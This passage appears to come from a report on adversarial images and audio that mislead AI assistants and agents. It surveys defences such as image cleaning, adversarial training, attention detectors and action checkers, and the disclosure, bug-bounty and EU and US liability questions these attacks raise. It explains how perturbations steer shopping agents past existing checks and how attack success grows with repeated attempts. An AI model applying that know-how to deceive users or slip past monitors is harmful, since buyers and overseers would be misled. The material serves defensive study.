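The easiest defence is to process every picture before the model receives it, to try to destroy the perturbation while keeping the content. Han and colleagues tested this on web agents, using product pictures altered with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They kept only tasks that the agents could do on unaltered pages, so accuracy on those pages without a defence was 100% by design.

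| Processing | Accuracy on unaltered pages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Blur didn't impair the agents' ordinary work, but it stopped only about a tenth of the attacks. Only the stronger noise halved the attacks' success rate, but it also made the agents fail at about four in ten ordinary tasks. JPEG compression at the same quality had removed nearly all the effect of the altered clothing pictures in Seip and Hein's mock shop. The Utah team used a different attack with twice the budget, so developers can't assume that a setting that stops one attack will stop another.

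Han and colleagues also randomised the labels by which an agent refers to items on a page. An item normally labelled A might become D7F3C9, with a new code at every step, so an image made in advance can't steer the model towards a known label. On 630 shopping tasks, this cut average attack success from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the agents' accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 100% to 15.9%, because the models rarely used the unfamiliar codes correctly. Much of the apparent protection may have come from agents that no longer worked. On one model, MiniCPM-o, the attack succeeded 5.5% of the time and the agent completed its ordinary task 5.3% of the time. Han and colleagues suggest that training models to use random labels might restore their accuracy, but they don't know whether the protection would last.

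A more elaborate kind of cleaning, called purification, adds noise to the picture and has an image-generating model redraw it without the noise. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes this as promising but says it often takes a lot of computing power, and that simpler changes to the input often reduce performance on unaltered pictures. Redrawing could also alter small details that matter, such as the dose printed on a medicine box.

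Another method, randomised smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model returns most often. Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. No perturbation with a total size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change that answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

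If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies get the same answer, R is about 0.32. A perturbation that moves every value in a 224-by-224-pixel picture by 8/255 has a total size of about 12.2, about 38 times R, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The noise in this example is already strong, at about 64 steps out of 255. Zhang and colleagues say that these guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to notice, and that the method takes a great deal of computation. It also suits a classifier with a fixed list of labels better than an assistant that can word the same answer in many ways.

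### Training on adversarial images

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for the perturbation that does most harm to the current model, then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, the developer looks for model settings θ that minimise the average, over the training pictures x and their correct answers y, of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L measures how wrong the model's output is, and the maximum is over every perturbation δ within the budget ε. The method takes a lot of computation because the search must be repeated as the model changes.

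Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as one of the few defences that have survived serious testing. But they say it becomes impractical for large models, doesn't protect against kinds of attack that weren't included in the training, and makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) measures that loss of accuracy for CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with captions. Existing methods left the model with 49% to 56% accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas the study's own method, which concentrates on the network's early layers, kept it at 64% to 67%. In a separate test of choosing captions for pictures, one established form of adversarial training lowered the share of correct first choices from 86.0% to 78.3%, while the best version of the new method lowered it only to 83.6%.

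The drawbacks are shrinking, but the protection is still partial. The best version averaged only 57.2% accuracy under attack. The tests included perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, well below the 8/255 and 16/255 used in successful attacks on commercial assistants. They also measured a matching model on its own, and an assistant built on a sturdier encoder might gain less.

### Detectors inside the model

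A developer can monitor a model's internal calculations, but a platform that hosts an adversarial image usually can't. Researchers have made recordings that control what audio models reply, and they also tested several ways to detect the attack.

The simple defences did badly. Warning the model about injected instructions and giving it examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to compare its reply with the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary recordings. This check did especially badly when the attack made the model refuse the request or claim that it couldn't hear, since neither reply looks malicious.

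Their best detector measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. The adversarial recordings drew attention away from the user's words. The detector caught 93% of them, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were adversarial. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, those figures fell to 69% and 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. The detector still had some value, but much less than the first test suggested.

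False alarms would also be a nuisance. If the first test used equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones. An assistant can handle a false alarm more gently than a platform that deletes posts, for instance by asking for another recording or photograph.

This detector checks whether a model is neglecting its user's request, so it is better at catching prompt injection than misperception. A model that mistakes a death cap for an oyster mushroom may still give the user's question its usual weight and try to help, so the detector could miss the mistake.

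### Comparing several readings

An assistant could also examine a picture several times and check whether its answers agree. *VALD* (2026) describes a system in which a quick first check lets most ordinary pictures through. The model answers questions about several slightly changed versions of each remaining picture, and the system combines the answers, giving more weight to details that agree. The study reports good accuracy on both altered and ordinary pictures, but notes that if the model makes the same mistake about every version, its wrong answers will reinforce each other. The first check is also more likely to miss an altered picture if it lets more pictures through to save time.

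The system in *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) rewords the user's question, breaks it into simpler parts and combines the answers, without changing the model. The paper reports consistent gains against several kinds of attack and competitive accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Rewording is less promising if the encoder has already misread the picture. In one example from Nie and colleagues, an altered image made six commercial models respond as if it showed a market, whether they were describing it or answering a question about it. Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not reliably prevent such errors. One attack image failed on GPT-5.5 without reasoning but worked when the model reasoned at length.

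Whether voting helps depends on how often each reading is wrong and whether the readings make the same mistakes. Suppose an assistant takes five readings and gives the majority answer, and each reading has an independent 30% chance of being wrong in the way the attacker wants. The majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, roughly half the rate for one reading. If each reading has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 84% of the time, so voting makes the attack more effective. If all five readings share the same mistake, voting changes nothing and takes five times as much computation.

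### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Some defences are meant to limit the damage when the model is fooled. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises a social media feed does not need to run programs or open the user's password files. If the surrounding software blocks those actions, an image may still make the model write a harmful command, but the command will not run.

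Asking the user to confirm helps with actions that the agent sometimes needs to take, such as sending an email or paying a bill. In the audio tests, one Mistral model sent the user's calendar to a stranger less often than the other models because it tended to ask first. But confirmation takes time, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The request also has to show the exact action, because a summary written by the fooled model could repeat its mistake.

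A second program can check each action against the user's request. This works best if the checker doesn't receive the picture, since the same perturbation might mislead it too. A checker given only the request "summarise my feed" and the proposed action "delete this folder" could detect that they don't match.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes controls for Dots, its always-on personal agents. Each agent has its own computer, and users choose which apps to connect and set rules for what the agent may do on its own. A separate check runs before the agent acts. How much that check would help against an altered image depends partly on whether it relies on the agent's own description of the image.

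Checks of this kind have a blind spot, which shows in the Utah team's tests of three existing defences:

| Defence | What it examines | Accuracy on unaltered pages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 91.9% |
| WebSentinel | Instructions hidden in the page's text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency Check | Whether separate captions match the agent's view of the pictures | 92.5% | 90.5% |
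| WebGuard | Whether the proposed action is risky | 100% | 91.9% |

Han and colleagues explain that their attack can work without producing any of the signals these defences rely on. The page contains no hidden instruction, and clicking on a rug is normal when the customer has asked for one. A checker that is given only the request and the action would probably approve the click too. A spending limit would cap the loss, but the customer would still get the wrong rug.

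The most thorough approach is to keep untrusted content from controlling what the assistant does. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material and returns information from them, but it can't call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can, for example, block private files from being sent to an address found in a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

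That loss is small compared with the losses from heavy image cleaning. However, the design suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance. An agent that works from screenshots often has to see the screen before choosing its next step, so untrusted pictures influence its choices throughout the task. The second model can also return false information. For example, if the plan is to buy the best watch on the page, and that model mistakes a candy watch for an Apple Watch, the software will buy the candy watch.

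### When the answer is the harm

None of these controls helps someone who asks whether a mushroom is safe and gets the wrong answer, because the assistant has taken no action that software could block. Zhang and colleagues propose changing how assistants and platforms present such answers.

Zhang and colleagues' first suggestion is that assistants explain their reasoning more fully, since longer answers tend to reveal what the model perceived. A developer could require even a one-line safety verdict to name the drug or species it is about. This would add only a few words, but it works only if the user can spot the mistake. Someone who can't tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom will learn little from an answer that calls the death cap an oyster mushroom. Zhang and colleagues support the idea with individual examples but didn't measure how many users would catch the error.

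They also suggest that platforms limit the reach of an assistant's verdicts or label them as possibly manipulated. Limiting reach protects other people who might see the verdict, but not the person who asked for it. A label could warn that person, but if every answer about a picture carried the same label, users couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

Their third proposal is retractions, in which a company that finds an answer was false could send a correction to the people who saw it. An assistant's maker is well placed to do this if it keeps a record of who asked about the picture. The correction would still come too late for anyone who had already acted on the answer, for example by eating a poisonous mushroom.

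### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report safety tests of new models and now cover prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones, which reach the model through outside content such as pictures posted by strangers. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded and about one indirect attack in 35. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.6.

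Anthropic tests prompt injection separately in coding, computer use and browser use. One of its system cards also lists outside testers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find successful attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted injection better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

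How often attacks succeed depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 working from a screen. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Even so, a model card that gives only the one-attempt rate would understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Later Claude models have improved, so these figures don't describe them.

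In 2025, Google DeepMind said that it continually tests past, current and future versions of Gemini with attacks that adapt to the model's defences. The attacks it described placed written instructions in material that Gemini retrieves for its user.

Optimised perturbations appear much less often in this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its chapter on robustness into jailbreaks and prompt injection, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) uses the same two headings. Anthropic's headings for injection tests don't mention perturbations either. A test of computer use may well include instructions that the model reads off the screen, but a good score on those doesn't show that the model can resist a perturbation, let alone that it would recognise a death cap in an altered photograph.

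The success rates for perturbed images on commercial models have come from outside researchers, who have to build their images on other models. A developer can examine its own model's internals, so it could measure the worst case directly. It could also keep a fixed set of altered pictures, test each new version of the model on them and on the originals, and publish both error rates.

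## Who is responsible for putting it right?

No single party can end the harm from an adversarial image. The company that could repair the model usually can't delete the file. The platform hosting it can, but usually doesn't know that the file fooled anyone. Most systems for reporting flaws assume that a flaw is in one product and that the product's maker can fix it. As of December 2026, someone who posts such an image to cheat people is probably breaking the law in both the European Union and the United States. But if the victims lose only money, it is hard to find anyone besides the poster with a clear duty to compensate them.

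### What each party can see and change

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Person who posts the file | How they altered it and why | Can delete the original, but not other people's copies |
| Platform that hosts it | The file, matching copies on its own service and the account behind them | Can remove or recompress those copies and suspend the account |
| Developer of the model | How the model responds to the file, once somebody supplies it | Can retrain the model, filter its input and correct false answers |
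| Company that deploys the assistant | Its customers' requests and the agent's actions | Can limit spending and permissions, or switch to another model |
| User | The picture and the answer | Can check the answer, complain or return the goods |

Sometimes one company has several of these roles. X and Grok belong to the same group, which could delete a picture and correct Grok's answers about it without asking anyone else. Amazon hosts product listings and runs a shopping assistant. But if a shopper uses another company's agent on Amazon, Amazon is responsible for the listings and the other company for the agent.

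The company that deploys an assistant often rents the model from a developer. It can't retrain that model, but it decides whether the assistant may spend $50 or $5,000 without asking. It may also have to answer for what the assistant tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. No attacker was involved, so the case doesn't settle who is responsible when an attacker's image causes the error.

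### Telling one company about everybody's flaw

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the product's maker, agree to keep quiet for a fixed period, and then publish. The delay gives the maker time to repair the product before criminals learn about the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues followed this custom with xAI. They wrote to its public security channel on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months. They had received no response when they published their study. They don't mention notifying any other company, although their altered pictures also misled models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta. They chose xAI because Grok's account on X was the most prominent product affected. They defend publication by arguing that the weakness probably exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and that openness encourages work on defences.

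The AudioHijack team, Chen and colleagues, reported their altered recordings to Mistral AI and Microsoft, whose commercial voice models they had attacked, and sent both companies working examples. The study describes no repair by either company. The team also tested several defences, which gave the companies some evidence about what might help.

A private report works best when a repair will be ready soon and secrecy protects people until then, and adversarial images don't meet either condition well. The Zurich team used a method about ten years old, so two months of silence would have hidden very little from a capable attacker. xAI also could not have written a patch in two months that reliably made Grok interpret images as people do. It could have limited Grok's answers about pictures or added warnings to them, and an early report would have helped with that.

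Deadlines for ordinary software are also getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time the company gives others to respond to flaws it finds in their products from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. This policy doesn't cover reports about Claude. A month may be enough to correct a line of code, but it is very little time to retrain a model and check that the new version isn't worse.

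Reporting to one company also leaves the others uninformed. Researchers who find that the same pictures mislead ten commercial models would need to contact every developer, and they would still miss the companies that have built products on those models. Chipmakers faced a similar problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design. Google's researchers told Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017, and the companies worked on repairs with the makers of operating systems until the news came out in January 2018. Those companies already knew whom to contact. Developers of AI models have less practice at this kind of coordination, and nobody can notify everyone who has downloaded an open model.

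### What bug bounties accept

A company's bug bounty rules show which flaws it considers its responsibility. These programmes tend to accept reports of attacks that make an assistant do something harmful, and exclude those that only make it say something false.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March. It covers cases in which "attacker text" takes over someone else's agent at least half the time and makes it leak data or act harmfully. An adversarial picture contains no text, so a strict reader could exclude it. A separate clause covers other potentially harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material, which might include buying the wrong product. Other flaws can qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A picture that makes ChatGPT call a dangerous medicine safe leads directly to harm, but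 it could be excluded because no discrete step would repair the underlying weakness.

Google's (2023) criteria for rewarding vulnerability reports include an entry for "adversarial perturbation". A report qualifies if an attacker can reliably make a security control misclassify something and gain from it, but not if the wrong output offers no feasible path to harm. A picture that slips past a filter for banned images would qualify. A mushroom photograph that causes an assistant to mislead a user might not, since the assistant isn't a security control. Under the same criteria, issues that Google already knows about earn no reward, and researchers have known about adversarial images since 2013.

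Those criteria may no longer apply. In October 2025 Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as content problems, though Google still encourages people to report them. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door among the bugs that qualify. Both accounts can be right if Google pays for the unlocked door but not for the injection itself. An agent that spends a customer's money on the wrong watch is a case somewhere between unlocking a door and giving a bad answer.

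Microsoft has published a guide to rating the severity of AI flaws, with a category called input perturbation that covers adversarial examples. The rating sensibly depends on what the system does with the wrong output, but including a flaw in the guide doesn't commit Microsoft to paying for reports of it or fixing it. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on many topics, but an altered product photograph doesn't bypass any safeguard. xAI has a channel for security reports, but it was silent after the Zurich report, so it is unclear whether it treats a misread picture as a security flaw.

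Companies reasonably fear inviting reports about every wrong answer. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google stopped accepting product reports through its open-source bounty after automated submissions surged, many of them invalid. Assistants make mistakes about ordinary pictures every day, and a programme that paid for reports of those mistakes would receive more than it could handle. Requiring the unaltered picture with each report would remove most of them, because the company could compare the assistant's answers about the two pictures.

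### Where to record the flaw

Security teams track flaws through CVE, a public catalogue that gives each one a number. An entry normally concerns a weakness in named products, and CVE's rules for counting entries depend on whether flaws can be fixed independently. This can work for AI products. EchoLeak, an attack in which text in an email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot leak a company's data, received a CVE number in 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw by changing its service.

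A misperception attack is harder to enter in a catalogue. One altered photograph may mislead six models whose makers share no code, and each maker would need to repair its own model. Giving each model a separate catalogue number would hide the common cause, but if all six shared one number, it would be unclear who was responsible for it. The catalogue also couldn't list a fixed version of any of the models, because none exists.

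CWE, a companion list of types of weakness, has a broader entry covering recognition systems that handle adversarial perturbations badly. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies deal with shared flaws, published a warning about classifiers in general. Developers can learn from these records that the problem exists, but a marketplace could not learn from them that a particular photograph is misleading shopping agents this week.

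The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists the AudioHijack study in its AI incidents and hazards monitor. The entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), shows the limits of an automated record. Its AI-written summary calls the signals inaudible, although the researchers altered audible recordings and did not test them on listeners.

The most widely read list of AI security risks, published by the non-profit foundation OWASP, now mentions pictures and sound. OWASP released the 2026 ranking in August and describes it as drawing on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says fewer successful attacks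 reach public databases because teams fight injection hard. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the threat were smaller than practitioners think.

*AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese series on AI security, reports that the new definition of prompt injection covers images, audio, video and inputs that users may never see. Invicti, a security company, describes hiding instructions in such media as an attack that is increasingly viable and mostly undefended against. OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

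This helps with pictures that carry instructions, but a picture of a death cap that the model mistakes for an oyster mushroom carries none. The closest OWASP heading is misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP defines it by its effect, a false output that seems credible. Infosecurity Magazine lists its causes as hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data. A developer who addressed only those causes could overlook a deliberate attack on what the model perceives.

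Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want a standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. They also propose a coordination centre that would pass one report to every company it might concern. A report about an adversarial photograph would go to the developers, the firms that deploy their models and the platforms that host copies.

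The proposal deals with the part of the problem that individual bounties can't, but it would also send a working file to many more people, any of whom could leak it. The centre could limit this risk by describing the attack widely and sending the file only to companies that need it for testing. Six large American companies had already agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The six didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, and the agreement concentrates on grave dangers, so it isn't well suited to something like a misleading product photograph.

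### One watch and three shopping agents

An example shows how the law divides responsibility. Suppose a seller lists a cheap watch on a large online marketplace for $50. The description is true, and the photograph looks to people like the watch they will receive, but the seller has altered the photograph so that AI models perceive a luxury watch. Shopping agents from three companies choose the watch for 1,000 customers who asked for the best watch under $60 and would otherwise have got a better one.

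The case is invented, but each part has some basis. All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested recommended a cheap watch over a better one after a similar change. Sellers also have a motive. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants recommend the companies in future. Those instructions were text, and many of the companies may have regarded the practice as aggressive marketing.

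Each customer has lost the difference in price between two watches, perhaps $20. Few would notice, and nobody would sue. If one in 100 complained to the company behind their agent, the ten complaints would be split among three companies. The marketplace might spot the problem more easily, because any unusual number of returns would show up on one listing.

### What European law requires

Several of the relevant EU laws are new, and their dates matter.

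| EU law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In full effect since February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Originally due in August 2026; lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

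The seller is the easiest party to blame. EU consumer law bans misleading commercial practices, but the test is their effect on an average consumer, and this photograph misleads only software. The seller could argue that no consumer saw anything false. A regulator could reply that the practice as a whole distorted what people bought, which is also grounds for a ban if the seller fell short of professional diligence. National criminal law may fit better. In Germany, for instance, computer fraud includes enriching oneself by improperly influencing the result of data processing, so the prosecutor need not show that a person was deceived.

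Proving intent could be difficult, because an image editor or a compression program also changes pixels, and the seller could blame one of those.

Under the Digital Services Act, the marketplace must let people report illegal content. It can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. A notice gives it that knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination. A complaint that an agent chose a bad watch would fail that test. A complaint with the original photograph, the altered copy and three models' answers might pass, but a shopper couldn't produce one, and the Act doesn't oblige the agents' developers to send one. Governments also can't require the marketplace to monitor everything it hosts.

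The marketplace must also collect the names and contact details of its traders, so investigators should be able to find the seller. If the marketplace learns that somebody sold an illegal product through its service, it must inform recent buyers. That duty probably doesn't apply here, because the watch is legal and only its photograph is suspect.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have a broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection and risks from deliberate manipulation of their service. A large marketplace could reasonably include altered photographs in that assessment, but it could also argue that the error occurred in another company's agent. X would find that harder to argue, because Grok is part of its own service. Sexualised images made by Grok prompted the European Commission to open an investigation in January 2026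 into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks. The same duty could also cover images that mislead Grok.

The AI Act has the most exact wording on what developers must do, but it helps least in this case. Article 15 requires measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and names adversarial examples. But it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Choosing a watch isn't on the list, so the postponement makes no difference here. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Those duties concern systemic risks and grave harm, so they don't cover 1,000 disappointing watch purchases.

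The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include susceptibility to altered images, perhaps more broadly than its drafters intended. An agent that comes as a browser or an app is likely to count as a product under the Act, together with the remote services it needs to work, but one that exists only as a website may not. A maker that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, and must tell affected users. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, but this kind of vulnerability may never have a fix.

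So if one of the three developers found reliable evidence of the seller's trick, the Act might already require that company to report it. Nobody has tested whether regulators would read the Act this way. If they did, all three companies' reports would go to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, who could see that the reports involved the same photograph. This is the closest current European law comes to the shared reporting that Longpre and colleagues want.

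The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money wasted on a poor purchase, so the 1,000 customers would get nothing under it. Those who bought from a professional seller have a better remedy than any law that mentions AI gives them, because they can usually return the goods within 14 days without giving a reason.

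The directive would matter if the watch were instead a faulty charger that burned down a house. The charger's maker would be the obvious defendant. The owner might also claim against the agent's developer, arguing that an agent is defective if a stranger can steer it towards a dangerous product. The seller's part in the fire wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to the owner. The developer could hardly claim that the weakness was unknown, but it could argue that people aren't entitled to expect perfect vision from any current model. A court would also have to decide whether the agent's bad choice was a defect in software or merely wrong information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

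### What American law requires

The seller also faces the most liability under American law, though there are similar doubts about who was deceived. A prosecutor could charge the seller with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over a network. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair as well as deceptive practices, and a practice can be unfair without a false statement to a person.

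The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer-misuse law, fits less well. It punishes people who access computers without authority, or who deliberately damage them by sending data. The seller uploaded a photograph to a site that invites photographs, and the agents fetched it themselves. The Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. A prosecutor could argue that the photograph impaired the integrity of the agents' decisions, but an agent that picks the wrong watch and then works normally is a weak example of damage. The law is a much better fit for an image that makes an agent delete files or send out a private calendar.

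Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the marketplace from most claims that would treat it as the publisher of what its users post. The protection doesn't end when somebody reports the photograph, so an American marketplace has less legal reason than a European one to act on the report. A federal law in effect since 2023 still requires American marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers.

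The agents' developers have a weaker claim to the same protection. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, and a company loses that protection for content it helped to create. The seller provided the photograph, but the developer's own model generated the sentence "this is the best watch under $60". Courts have not yet settled how far the protection extends to such answers.

Even without that protection, a developer would be liable only if the customer had a valid claim. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software or information as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's death to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, and the parties later settled. Even if other courts allow such cases, product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial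 loss. The watch buyers would therefore have to rely on contract or consumer protection law, and the developer's terms of service will usually limit what they can recover.

The customers also can't easily cancel the purchase. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the agents' actions. The watch matches its description, so the customers depend on the marketplace's return policy.

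### Where should the main duty fall?

The case for holding developers responsible is that a more robust model is protected against every copy of an adversarial photograph, including copies on sites whose operators ignore complaints. Deleting the photograph protects people on only one site, and only until somebody reposts it. Developers can also examine their own models, and they decide how confidently an assistant talks about pictures. Economists of law often place liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That is seldom the shopper, who uses an AI agent to avoid inspecting every listing.

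Developers could be held responsible even though they don't know how to fix the problem, because the law often requires care without requiring success. They could have a duty to test each new model on altered pictures, publish the results, make assistants ask users before large purchases, and warn customers once an attack is confirmed. A duty to prevent every misperception would be impossible to meet, and companies might respond by withdrawing useful features, such as descriptions of pictures for blind people. Zhang and colleagues argue that the authority people give these systems should match their actual robustness rather than their apparent sophistication. The more limited duty would put that into practice without waiting for a fix.

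People who think platforms should be responsible argue that a marketplace can remove a listing in minutes, protecting the customers of all three agents at once, while retraining takes months. They add that the marketplace knows who the seller is and earns a fee on each sale.

Platforms can reply that they would have to find the altered pictures first, and that searching every upload would mostly flag innocent ones. This is a good argument against requiring platforms to search, but a much weaker one against requiring them to respond when a developer sends the altered file and evidence of its effect. Platforms already handle complaints about counterfeit goods in much the same way, without inspecting every item. A marketplace would still need some way to check the evidence, or a seller could use false reports to remove a rival's honest listings.

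Dividing the duty makes sense because different companies hold the evidence and the means of acting on it, but each may then wait for the others, so the division would have to be specific. The developer should carry the main burden, because only it can establish that the model misread the picture and because its work remains useful after any single file is gone. It would have to tell the host within a fixed time, and the host would then have its own deadline to examine the listing, look for copies and reply. Neither would need to prove who altered the picture before protecting other customers.

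Open models are the hardest case for this arrangement. The developer can release a better version but can't make anyone install it, and some developers will have stopped work on the model or shut down. A company that runs the old model as a shopping agent chose it, profits from it and could replace it, so the main duty should pass to that company. If somebody runs the model at home for their own shopping, only the marketplace and the shopper are left to act.
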